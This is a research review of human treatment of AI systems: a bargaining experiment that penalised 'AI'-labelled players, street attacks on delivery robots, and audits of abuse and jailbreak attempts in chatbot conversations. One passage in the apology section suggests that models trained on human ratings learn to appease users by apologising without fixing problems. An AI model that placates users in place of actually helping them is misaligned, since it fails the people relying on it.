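In the game run by Godazgar and colleagues, the screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but a person made every decision. This kept machine behaviour from affecting the results. Each group began with three people, who played ten rounds together. The analysis covers 2,234 people in 776 groups, all recruited in the United States.

The experimenters assigned people to positions at random and rotated the labels across groups, so players with either label should have been equally skilled on average. Players saw their opponents' labels but not their own, so nobody could act like a machine on purpose. Any gap in earnings between the labels therefore had to start with how others reacted to them. Those reactions could then change players' own behaviour, for example if someone who kept getting poor offers learned to settle for less.

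In each round, the group divides 12 points. Players bargain by moving around a triangular grid on which every cell is one possible division. When two players occupy the same cell for ten seconds, the deal closes, and the third player can join them before then. Anyone outside the deal gets nothing. Points lose value steadily over two minutes:

payoff = points × £0.255 × (1 − seconds elapsed / 120)

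Suppose Ann and Ben appear to the others as humans and Cal appears as an AI. Ann proposes 6 points for herself, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cal. Ben moves to her cell and the ten-second countdown starts. Cal can accept the 2 points or try to break up the deal by offering Ben 6. If Ben stays and Cal accepts, the three might close the deal after 24 seconds, when a point is worth £0.204. Ann then earns £1.22, Ben £0.82 and Cal £0.41.

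An even split would have given each of them £0.82. If Cal had refused to join and the others had stayed, Cal would have earned nothing and the two points would have been lost. Cal is in a weak position once two others agree, whatever the label. The label can affect who ends up in that position and how much the others offer.

At the end, the software picked one round at random and paid each player a bonus equal to their earnings in it, so players had a reason to take every round seriously.

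### What the label cost

In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, and those presented as human earned £0.879. The gap was about 18% (d = 0.44), and it did not clearly grow or shrink over the ten rounds.

When human-labelled players faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they first offered the "human" 3.33 points and the "AI" 2.39. AI-labelled players, who did not know their own label, made similar opening offers (3.23 and 2.58).

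AI-labelled players joined 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players. They also earned less when they did join (£0.873 against £0.996). Godazgar and colleagues calculated how much each difference contributed, using the fact that average earnings equal the chance of being in a deal multiplied by the average payoff from it:

- Exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × the average of the two payoffs ≈ £0.044
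- Worse terms: (£0.996 − £0.873) × the average of the two inclusion rates ≈ £0.106

Together these make up a gap of £0.150. This is slightly below the £0.154 difference between the two averages above because this calculation weights every round equally. Worse terms account for 71% of the £0.150 gap and exclusion for 29%. The split is only descriptive, since the players who got into deals may have differed from those who did not.

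Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of game to study gender. Women earned less than men, mostly because other players left them out of deals. The "AI" players were usually included, but on poor terms, which looks more like exploitation than avoidance. Checking only whether AI representatives are included in deals would therefore miss most of the disadvantage.

More than half of the deals included all three players, and even in those deals human-labelled players earned about £0.117 more than AI-labelled ones. The last player to join a three-way deal received the least, about 2.6 points less than the first. But AI-labelled players were not noticeably more likely to join last, and they received about half a point less than human-labelled ones even when the analysis accounted for joining order.

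The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with two human-labelled players (£0.223) as in groups with one (£0.117). A likely reason is that a lone "AI" faces two people who can make a deal with each other, while players in a group with two "AIs" have less choice of partner. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

The label seems to have moved money between players without reducing the group's total. Average payoffs add up to about £2.42 per round both for a group with one "AI" and for a group in which everyone appeared human. In the mixed group, the two players labelled human each earned more than players in an all-human group, and the player labelled AI earned less.

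About 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AI labels, which probably made the measured gap smaller. Nearly a third of those who joined a group are not in the final sample, mostly because they dropped out. This may also have affected the gap, but Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether the share missing differed by label.

### Predictions that failed or held only in part

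Godazgar and colleagues publicly registered five predictions before collecting data. The results supported two of them, that AI-labelled players would earn less and that they would receive lower opening offers.

The researchers also predicted that players would prefer human partners. When players labelled as human faced one "human" and one "AI" opponent and made a two-player deal, it was with the "human" 62.9% of the time. For players labelled as AI, the figure was 52.8%, not clearly different from an even split. Both partners have to agree to a deal, so these figures reflect more than one person's preference.

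The fourth prediction was that players would keep more points in deals with "AI" partners. They kept 5.37 points with an "AI" and 5.26 with a "human", but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The original plan specified a more lenient test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. On that test, the difference in points would be significant (p = 0.044), but the difference in money would not (p = 0.076).

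This seems to conflict with the finding that AI-labelled players got worse terms. Part of the explanation is that the fourth prediction concerned only two-player deals, while much of the inequality arose in three-player deals. In a three-player deal, the other two players can share whatever the "AI" gives up, so neither has to gain much.

Finally, the researchers expected the penalty to shrink if the AI represented a person. They told some participants that their group might include AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The penalty was £0.160 with the first description and £0.148 with the second. The data do not show that the description made a difference, but they do not quite rule out a small effect.

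In the survey after the game, participants were moderately willing to have an AI negotiate for them, with an average of 4.11 on a six-point scale. If the delegation result carries over to real negotiations, people who do so may receive lower offers because an AI represents them.

### Low moral standing or a guess about how machines bargain

Godazgar and colleagues leave open why players offered less to opponents labelled as AI. Players may think a machine deserves less than a person. They may also expect it to accept less, because a program that only maximizes points should take two points over none, while an offended human might refuse. Someone with great respect for AI could make a low offer for the second reason.

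The Trust game shows that people can treat machines worse even when they don't have to guess what the machine will do. Second players knew what their partner had done and made the final decision, and most still took everything from the AI. They may have had low regard for the machine, but another explanation is that it had no use for the money. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this by telling some participants that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, though an institution may attract less sympathy than a person.

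The bargaining experiment gives mixed evidence about why "AI" opponents received low offers. Players had ten rounds to discover that these opponents bargained like people. If the low offers had come from a mistaken guess that "AI" opponents would accept them, the gap should have narrowed. Instead, human-labelled players' opening offers came to favour "human" opponents slightly more, which suggests that low regard played a part. However, AI-labelled players may have learned to accept poor offers, which would have made the guess correct.

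The delegation result points the other way. If players gave less only because machines do not matter morally, they should have given more when a person stood to lose the money. An expectation that AI bargains weakly would apply equally whether the agent acted for itself or for someone else. But participants may not have thought about the person behind the AI, so this evidence is weak too.

A better test would vary whether the opponent can refuse. Participants would divide 12 points with an opponent labelled as human or AI. In half the sessions, the opponent could reject the offer, leaving both sides with nothing. In the other half, it would have to accept. All opponents would play for the same charity, so that points given to an AI would do as much good as points given to a human.

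If participants offered the AI less even when it could not refuse, their expectations about what it would accept could not be the reason. If they did so only when it could refuse, low moral standing would be a poor explanation. If they offered it less in both cases, but the gap was larger when it could refuse, that would suggest that both reasons matter. The experimenters could also measure these expectations directly by paying participants for correctly predicting the lowest offer each opponent would accept.

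It would be best to do all this within one game, because comparing one study's dictator game with another's bargaining game could be misleading. Lee, Lucas and Gratch (2021) found in *Comparing mind perception in strategic exchanges* that changing how much of a mind a machine seems to have affects people differently in simple games of division than in a longer negotiation.

Such an experiment would still not show whether people who give machines less also feel threatened by them. The Stag Hunt result makes rivalry seem an unlikely motive, but its participants had no job or reputation to lose to their partner.

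## Attacks on delivery robots in the street

Delivery robots compete with human couriers for work and travel on pavements, where passers-by can attack them. Most are lockable boxes on wheels that use cameras and software to carry takeaway meals to customers. In March 2026 the delivery service Uber Eats introduced robots from Avride in Philadelphia and from Starship Technologies in Sheffield. Within weeks, people had attacked robots in both cities.

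### What people did

Some of the first attacks in Philadelphia happened over the St Patrick's Day weekend, when late-night revellers kicked a robot, sat on it and humped it, according to Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that someone also wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot that month. 6abc's *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (2026) describes two people who kicked another robot until it fell over, then set it back on its wheels.

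The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, a reprint of a New York Times report, lists attacks in other American cities. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. They posted the video with the caption "Protecting the world from AI", and it got nearly 2.5 million views.

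In Sheffield, vandals tore the aerials off two of Starship's roughly 15 delivery robots and sprayed them with slogans such as "off our streets". Sheffield Tribune's *Robot wars are raging in Meersbrook* also describes a woman who tipped a robot on its side to stop it making deliveries, and called this "non-destructive civil disobedience". Other people trapped robots by putting traffic cones behind them. Starship withdrew the robots in August, after five months. In Retail Systems' *Starship Technologies ‘pulls delivery robots’ from Sheffield after 5 months*, a company spokesman calls this a commercial decision and denies that vandalism was a factor.

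Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, spent months blocking delivery robots in Philadelphia by standing in front of them, usually for 10 or 15 minutes at a time. On 14 October 2026, police arrested her for disorderly conduct after she refused their orders to let one pass. Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, reports that Marvin plans to contest the charge and continue blocking robots. She did not damage the robot, so this was obstruction rather than an attack in the ordinary sense.

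### How often it happens

About 5,000 delivery robots operate in the United States, according to Dan Ives, a technology analyst at the investment bank Yorkville Ives. He told the New York Times that most deliveries pass without incident. Statistics on attacks are scarce. A Philadelphia police spokesperson said that a robot cannot call the police, so officers learn of an attack only if a person reports it.

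The companies therefore supply most of the numbers. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Ali Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, says that problems such as kicking and graffiti arise in less than 1% of 100,000 trips. This is only an upper limit, consistent with 900 incidents or with 20.

An older but more exact figure comes from Kiwibot, a start-up whose robots began delivering food to students in Berkeley, California, in 2017. Its chief executive, Felipe Chávez, told The Bold Italic for *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* that vandalism was reported in about 1,600 of the company's first 80,000 deliveries there, or 2%. The two figures are weak evidence that attacks have become rarer, because the companies worked in different places and may have counted different things. Kiwibot also had workers in Colombia supervising its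 robots remotely, who may have noticed incidents that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

Serve also claimed in 2023 that 99.9% of its deliveries succeeded. Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US* repeats this figure in a story about vandalism, but it doesn't measure vandalism, because a robot can be kicked and still complete its delivery.

A low rate per trip can still mean frequent trouble for each robot:

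days between incidents = 1 ÷ (incidents per trip × trips per day)

A robot that made ten trips a day would have an incident every five days at Kiwibot's rate, and every ten days at a rate of 1%. If 5,000 robots each made ten trips a day and only one trip in a thousand led to an incident, there would still be 50 incidents a day across the country, easily enough for a steady supply of videos on social media.

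Incidents are much rarer per person than per trip. If a robot passes 200 people on each trip and has trouble on 1% of trips, it passes about 20,000 people for every incident. The companies have good reason to understate the problem, but even if they do, the attackers are a tiny minority of the people who see the robots.

### Jobs, companies and pavements

Few attackers explain their motives, and those with a political cause talk to reporters more readily than people who kicked a robot on the way home from a bar. News coverage therefore probably makes political motives look more common than they are.

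Marvin told Hunt that she was protesting against corporations that replace human delivery workers to increase their profits. Spider's Web's *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa*, a Polish report, describes a passer-by in Washington state who refused to press a crossing button for a robot and shouted that machines were taking people's jobs. In Denver, a man trapped driverless Waymo taxis with traffic cones and threw eggs at them, in about 30 attacks. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that the man's car came from a fleet available to drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, so he may have been defending his livelihood, but nobody has identified him.

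In Berkeley, people often complained about Kiwibot as a company. It paid its Colombian supervisors less than $2 an hour, and the student government passed a bill condemning this. One graduate found the robots cute but was glad when Kiwibot seemed to be closing, because to her they stood for the gentrification that was pushing up rents. In Sheffield, residents objected to the robots' cameras, and one complained that a person who walked around filming houses all day would soon be in trouble with the police.

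People also object to the robots taking up pavement space. In an open letter to the British transport secretary, included in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, the pedestrian charity Living Streets warns that white canes and guide dogs cannot reliably detect the robots, and that a robot can leave a wheelchair user stuck if there is no dropped kerb nearby. The charity called for a ban in October 2026, as reported in Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). Landymore's *Delivery Robot Allegedly Smashes Through Bus Stop Window* reports that over 80% of residents who answered a survey in one Chicago ward opposed the robots. These objections show that many people dislike having robots on the pavement, but not that the same people kick them.

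### Amusement and an audience

Avride attributes much of the trouble to curiosity. In a statement to Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE*, the company described people stepping in front of a new robot to see how it would react, and losing interest within about a minute. Avride wants to expand, so it has a reason to favor this explanation, but curiosity fits some incidents better than protest does. The woman in Sheffield was trying to stop deliveries, but the two people who set their robot back on its wheels evidently were not.

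People may also enjoy kicking a robot because it looks alive. Kate Darling, a robot researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Bold Italic that movement and faces lead people to see robots as living agents even when they know that robots feel nothing. Some may find it satisfying to take out their aggression on something that looks like a victim but can't suffer. The Bold Italic's writer admitted wanting to knock a robot over and watch its wheels spin helplessly. But Darling thought that tension over the technology industry might matter more.

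Other attackers want viewers. Wilkins reports that accounts linked to Sigil Kult, a collective of online influencers, posted clips of an attack on a robot belonging to the company Coco. The motive in the Sacramento video is less clear. Its caption refers to a danger from AI in general, which fits the idea that people attack machines because they feel threatened, but the caption is also a good joke and a good way to attract viewers. The video doesn't show whether the men would have done it without a camera.

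### What people would do for $100

Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist, ran four experiments comparing two motives for violence for a doctoral dissertation at Temple University in Philadelphia. Ouellette told Temple Now (2026) that instrumental violence is a means to something else, such as money, status or attention, while moral violence is punishment, as when someone kicks a robot that seems to deserve it for being slow or in the way. Participants considered attacking a food delivery robot either for $100 or because it was malfunctioning or obstructing them.

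Money influenced participants more than stories about robots displacing workers. Ouellette told Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, that she had expected the opposite. In a survey of college students, about one in five said they would consider aggression toward a robot for $100, while the stories made no difference to participants' willingness to attack.

This last result is some evidence against the theory that job fears drive the attacks, though reading about other people's jobs is much less alarming than losing one's own. The comparison between money and punishment also depends on the amounts, since a hundred dollars is a lot for one kick and a stalled robot is a small annoyance. Someone who wouldn't kick a robot for blocking the pavement might do so after it ran over their foot, as happened to a woman in Philadelphia. The experiments measured what people were willing to do, and fewer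 might actually do it in the street.

The money in the laboratory is relevant to street attacks if attention works as a reward in the same way. Three men who get millions of views gain something, as does a teenager who makes his friends laugh. In such cases, the status at stake may be the attacker's own standing with other people, and the robot's rank may matter only because it makes the robot a safe target.

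Ouellette also found that participants were about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without them. This is bad news for companies that hope eyes and names will keep their robots safe. Kashani told the New York Times that Serve had given its robots both so that they would look innocuous.

An earlier conference talk on this research, *From Fiction to Friction* (Ouellette, 2025), differs slightly in reporting more aggression toward robots that the experimenters had described in dehumanising terms. Perhaps a contemptuous description makes people harsher even though a friendly face doesn't make them kinder. The dissertation also links dehumanisation to people's acceptance of harm. But "dehumanisation" is an odd word to use about a delivery robot, because saying that the robot lacks human qualities may be accurate, rather than insulting and wrong as it would be about a person.

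Humanlike qualities may also affect people in opposite ways. Keijsers, Kazmi and Eyssel reminded some people of threat, then studied how harshly they and others punished a robot. People who saw more of a mind in the robot tended to be more aggressive toward it if they had been reminded of threat, and less aggressive if they had not. If both groups meet the same robot, the effects of its face could cancel out.

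### hitchBOT and the children in the mall

People were attacking robots in public before robots delivered food. In 2015 hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that relied on strangers for lifts, set out across the United States after successful trips through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Two weeks later, someone in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* quotes Frauke Zeller, one of the robot's creators, calling this "quite a setback".

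*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model to predict when abuse was likely and used it to steer the robot away beforehand, which reduced the abuse.

For *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues then spent 13 days interviewing children about their reasons. The 23 children they interviewed were aged five to nine and had seriously abused the robot. Most had done it because they enjoyed it or were curious about how the robot would react, and they tended to see it as humanlike. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing to it.

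So believing that the robot could notice the abuse did not stop these children, and may have been part of the fun. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, and many others may have left it alone because they thought it could notice. The children's answers are also a poor guide to adults, who rarely took part in the abuse. But the answers do show that people can attack a robot without fearing for their jobs or resenting its owner, since few young children have views on automation.

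### "Clanker"

The insult "clanker" comes from *Star Wars*, where soldiers use it for enemy droids. It spread online in 2025, and people have since used it on robots in the street. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026) describes schoolchildren who surrounded a delivery robot near Independence Hall and shouted the word until a passer-by shooed them away. *Philadelphia is leading the fight against clankers* (2026), a post on the local blog The Liberty Line, cheers on the attacks and describes them as a war.

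"Clanker" copies the form of an ethnic slur, so it puts all robots in one group and ranks that group low. Its users may not mean this, since part of the joke is that a slur is meant to offend someone and a delivery robot can't be offended. Evidence of the word's use in these attacks is only anecdotal. It would be useful to know whether people who say "clanker" are more willing to harm a robot or just like the sound of the word.

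### People who help

Other people look after the robots. Jag Gonzalez, a 28-year-old in Los Angeles, told the New York Times that he found a robot face down on the pavement and set it upright, as he had done for other robots before. Three hours later, he saw a man kicking the same robot and tried to stop him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Philadelphia residents have freed stuck robots, and that one man patted a robot and told it he loved it.

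Berkeley students held a candlelight vigil for a Kiwibot that caught fire. The Hoot Leeds reports that customers in Leeds gave Starship's robots Christmas cards, and that 72% of residents' feedback in a survey was positive. Starship claims that 93% of people surveyed in Cambridge like the robots. Residents of Sheffield might have answered differently, as might people who have had to get a wheelchair past one.

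There are figures for vandalism of delivery robots but none for help. The robots' makers could collect them by counting how often passers-by help a stuck robot and how often they walk past. Ouellette counts failing to help a stuck robot as a form of abuse, which seems too broad, since most people who ignore one are probably just busy.

### The machine or its owner

In *Rage against robots*, Oravec argues for calling some attacks on robots hate crimes or hate incidents. Oravec says these labels would help to identify a general hostility to robots as autonomous and intelligent things.

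Anger at a company or the pleasure of breaking things can lead people to attack robots, even if they have no view about the rank of machines. Rental scooters make no decisions and have no faces, yet people have thrown them off bridges and set them on fire, according to The Bold Italic. Donald Hantula, a psychologist who supervised Ouellette, told Billy Penn that some vandalism happens whatever the target, and that delivery robots are the newest one. But someone destroyed hitchBOT, which had no company behind it and was taking nobody's job, so attacks can happen without either grievance.

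The explicit protests mostly target the robots' owners. Marvin wants to stop companies from replacing workers, and the Berkeley graduate liked the robots but resented what they stood for. But the robots' low status also plays a part. Marvin takes care not to block human pedestrians. In HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*, which reproduces CNN's story, she says she had not expected to be arrested because she was "impeding a machine" and not a person, and that she had assumed she had more rights than the robot. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, a 2020 Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians, with several of the same rights and duties, though they must give way to human pedestrians.

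In Sheffield, one resident overheard a woman scolding a friend for talking about a robot as if it were a person. She feared that once people did this, the robots would be there for good. People who want the robots gone therefore have a reason to keep the robots' status low, because a robot that people think of as a neighbour is harder to get rid of.

The man in Los Angeles who kicked the robot that Gonzalez had rescued is the best example of hostility to the machine itself. He crouched, looked into its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. People type similar insults to chatbots. But the man was unsteady on his feet and may have been drunk, so his hostility may not reflect a lasting opinion of robots.

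Low status probably makes people feel free to attack a robot more often than it gives them a motive. They bring their own motives, such as a grievance, boredom or a wish to be seen. This would explain why such different people do such similar things. It would also explain why money influenced Ouellette's participants more than the robot's offences did, since someone who thinks little of a robot has no need to punish it but also little reason to refuse $100. A company could test this by sending out identical robots, some with its own logo and some with a hospital's. If people attacked the hospital's robots just as often, anger at the company could not be the main reason.

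The robots do little in return. Avride's robots usually stop and wait until the person leaves. Starship's try to drive around anyone who blocks them or play a polite request to move. They sound a siren if someone tampers with them. Coco's robots also have an alarm, which the company's operations manager told Semafor tends to deter people.

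## Hostility toward chatbots in 777,000 conversations

Conversations with chatbots leave a written record, so abuse of chatbots is much easier to count than attacks on delivery robots. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations between people and 25 language models for insults, threats and other mistreatment. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and on a demonstration page for the Vicuna model.

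### Early counts

People insulted chatbots long before language models existed. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) studied conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that won a 2005 prize for its conversation. About 10% of the word stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. Users also kept trying to establish which speaker was the human and which was the machine. De Angeli and Brahnam suggested that people treat a talking computer as something between an object and a human.

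De Angeli told Tysome of Times Higher Education that fun could not entirely explain the abuse, and that some users seemed to feel that machines threatened humanity and had to learn their place. This would link the abuse directly to status, but it was De Angeli's impression from the conversations, and nobody had asked the users. Other users treated Jabberwacky with respect and compassion.

Later estimates varied widely. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched customers' conversations for keywords and found abuse in about 5% of the material, most of it sexually explicit. They cite earlier estimates of 11% and 30%.

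*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) sorted abuse of three chatbots by type. Sexual harassment made up 40% of the abusive examples, sexism 19% and attacks on the chatbot's intelligence 12%. Only the attacks on intelligence directly express a low opinion of a chatbot's ability. A chatbot with a female name and voice received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than one with no gender markers.

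### Two detectors that barely agree

Zeng and colleagues used two automatic detectors. The first was a list of word patterns that match phrases such as "you are useless". It covered profanity, insults, threats, identity hate, aggressive demands, false claims of authority, sexual coercion and jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's rules). The second was OpenAI's moderation classifier, a model that rates text for harassment, hate, sex, violence and self-harm.

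The word list flagged 31,755 of about 1.5 million user messages. The classifier flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate. Only 3,240 messages appear in both groups. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far two detectors agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The detectors agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They gave the same answer for 97.2% of messages, but chance alone would produce 96.8% agreement because both left nearly all messages unflagged. Kappa is 0.12, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

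The classifier and the word list disagree because they detect different things. The classifier misses polite jailbreaks. A request for a racist joke is toxic but doesn't attack the model. One common type of prompt told the model to imagine belonging to some group and say something toxic. The classifier flagged these prompts as harassment or hate, but the word list mostly didn't flag them.

### From 5% to 0.9%

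In total, 4.96% of user messages were flagged by at least one detector. This figure includes messages the classifier flagged for any reason, some of which are sexual or violent stories that are not hostile to the model. The figure falls to 3.00% if the classifier's flags are counted only for harassment and hate.

Many of the remaining flags are false alarms. For example, the insult pattern "waste of time" also matches a complaint about a meeting. Zeng and colleagues used a newer language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how many flags were genuine from samples of the flagged messages. It classified 82% of the jailbreak flags as genuine, but only 30% of the insult flags and 12% of the profanity flags. The patterns for aggressive demands often matched harmless prompts that asked for a yes or no answer.

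Applying these results to all the flagged messages gives the following estimate, with the last column rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Flagged by | Messages | Genuine share | Estimated genuine messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,500 |

The total is 0.90% of all user messages, or about one in 110.

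Most of these messages are not insults. Jailbreaks account for about 0.35% of all messages and sexual coercion for 0.32%. Profanity, insults and threats account for only about 0.13%, or one message in 800, after multiplying each flag rate by the share of flags that were genuine. Many of the jailbreaks were copies, as the 6,403 flagged messages contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Someone who pastes in a popular jailbreak to see what happens may feel no hostility.

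The detectors also missed some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, all involving pressure to produce content or play a role. If that rate held for the whole collection, the detectors would have missed far more cases than they caught. The sample was tiny and came from a small part of the data, but the true rate of mistreatment, including such pressure, could be much higher than 0.9%. The sample gives no sign that the detectors missed many insults.

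### Abuse before the model has replied

To compare models, Zeng and colleagues used only the classifier's flags for harassment and hate. The share of conversations with at least one such flag varied thirteenfold, from 0.54% for claude-1, an early Anthropic model, to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model.

Bad answers from fastchat-t5-3b cannot explain why users' first messages were flagged, because the model had not yet written anything in those conversations. The flag rate for first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a 36-fold difference. For messages that followed a reply, it ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%, less than a sevenfold difference. Counting repeated opening prompts only once reduced the difference for first messages to 15-fold, still much larger than the difference for later messages.

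Most of the variation therefore came from who used each model and what they wanted from it. Models with few restrictions attracted people who arrived with hostile or explicit prompts, so a model that received a lot of abuse may not have provoked it.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) shows how much hostility can depend on which users are studied. Chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility. The chatbot's behaviour also mattered, since fewer conversations were hostile in a second round, when it took a different approach.

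The comparison between models is weak evidence about abuse of the assistant, because the table above implies that only about 13% of the classifier's harassment and hate flags marked hostility toward it. The thirteenfold difference therefore mostly reflects how often people asked for toxic content, and the difference in actual abuse could be larger or smaller.

Some first messages may also be reactions to an earlier conversation. The data do not identify users, so a person who gave up on a model and opened a new chat with an insult would appear hostile from the start. The data also do not show which sessions hid the models' names, and people can only seek out a particular model if they know which one they are using.

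### What follows an apology

Zeng and colleagues then looked at 721,020 pairs, each made up of a model's reply and the user's next message. The word list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others, a difference of about 15 per thousand. The classifier flagged 1.73% and 0.64%, respectively. The word list showed the same pattern in 20 of the 23 models that the researchers analysed separately.

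Apologies that come without help may irritate people. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with a refusal or no real answer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained on human ratings may learn to appease users by apologising, without fixing the problem.

Another explanation is that failure causes both the apology and the anger. Suppose a model writes faulty code, the user politely points this out, and the model apologises and makes the same mistake again. The user may then swear at it, and would probably have done so even without the apology.

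The researchers partly tested this. After adjusting for refusals, the length of the reply and its place in the conversation, they found an odds ratio of 1.56 for hostility after an apology. It fell to 1.25 when they also adjusted for whether the user's previous message was hostile, so much of the link comes from users who were hostile before the apology. But the adjustment does not capture polite complaints, which are probably a common reason for a model to apologise.

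The word list might also have created some of the link, because it counts "stop apologizing" as an aggressive demand, and users mostly write that after the chatbot apologizes. This does not matter much, since the odds ratio was still 1.69 when the researchers left out the three least accurate categories, including demands.

Across models, the relationship ran the other way. Models that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models. These invented numbers show how both results can be true:

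| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an apology | 200 | 50 |
| Hostile messages after them | 4 (2%) | 4 (8%) |
| Replies without an apology | 800 | 950 |
| Hostile messages after them | 8 (1%) | 38 (4%) |
| All hostile messages | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |

For both models, hostility is twice as common after an apology as after other replies. But Model A apologises four times as often as Model B and receives less than a third as much hostility, so something other than apologies must explain the difference, such as better answers or calmer users.

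Zeng and colleagues suggest that apologetic models both attract calmer users and frustrate people less. Their data support the second explanation better. If apologetic models attracted calmer users, their users' first messages should also have been less hostile, but the correlation between apologizing and first-message hostility was close to zero (0.05). With only 24 models, neither correlation is precise. Experiments that vary chatbots' replies are a better test of whether apologies provoke people.

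### Early jailbreaks and later insults

Different kinds of mistreatment happen at different points in a conversation. People who want to override a model's rules often start with a prompt they have already written. The word list flagged jailbreaks, demands or false claims of authority in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages.

Profanity, insults, threats and identity hate started lower, at 0.84% of first messages, and reached 1.25% by the twelfth. The rate also rose among conversations with at least 12 user messages, from 0.53% in the second message to 1.25% in the twelfth, so the increase is not just because hostile users have longer conversations.

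Zeng and colleagues attribute the rise to growing frustration. However, these are raw flags, mostly for profanity, and only 12% of the sampled profanity flags were genuine. A long story with characters who swear could produce the same pattern.

Newer data give the frustration explanation more support. Searchable, a British company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, analysed 8 million messages that volunteers exchanged with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*, users most often became abusive when a chatbot didn't do what they asked (19%), gave a wrong answer (18%) or misunderstood a request (15%). Fewer abusive messages (8%) came straight after a refusal or a safety lecture, often about images of real people, according to CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети*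 (2026).

Over half of the abuse followed a failure by the chatbot. People can swear at a machine that fails, such as a jammed printer, without feeling that it threatens their status.

### Abuse in everyday use

Chatbot Arena's users were there to test models, and the models they tested are now more than three years old. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied more ordinary use, with 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website in April and May 2026. An AI system rated the user's tone in each:

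| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Blunt | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

The match with the 2023 audit's 0.9% is a coincidence. Zeng and colleagues counted messages, most of them jailbreaks or sexual coercion, while Shao and colleagues counted conversations in which the user was dismissive, condescending or hostile. Anthropic had already removed up to 5% of the conversations for breaking its rules, and some of those may have been abusive.

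"Blunt" means terse commands with no softening language. People use tools this way, so bluntness may reflect the low rank they give the chatbot. But they also type bare commands into search engines because it is quicker.

About half of the conversations (49.7%) involved some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Fewer than 2% of these would be rude even if they included every rude conversation. Failures may cause much of the abuse, but people usually respond to them without abuse, most often by correcting the chatbot or rewording the request.

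Abuse looks much more common when researchers count people. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* reports that 33% of the American users in Searchable's data had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. This is compatible with a low rate per conversation. If every conversation had a 0.9% chance of including rudeness, the chance that a user had been rude at least once after n conversations would be:

1 − (1 − 0.009)ⁿ

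After 45 conversations, this comes to about a third. In reality, some people are probably rude often and many never are.

Surveys differ widely on how many people are verbally hostile to chatbots. In a survey of 1,005 people by Bitkom, a German industry association, 6% said they had insulted an AI bot (9% of men and 3% of women), according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by the software company Tidio in which nearly 70% admitted swearing at chatbots out of frustration. The wording may explain part of the gap, since someone can swear at a chatbot without feeling they have insulted it.

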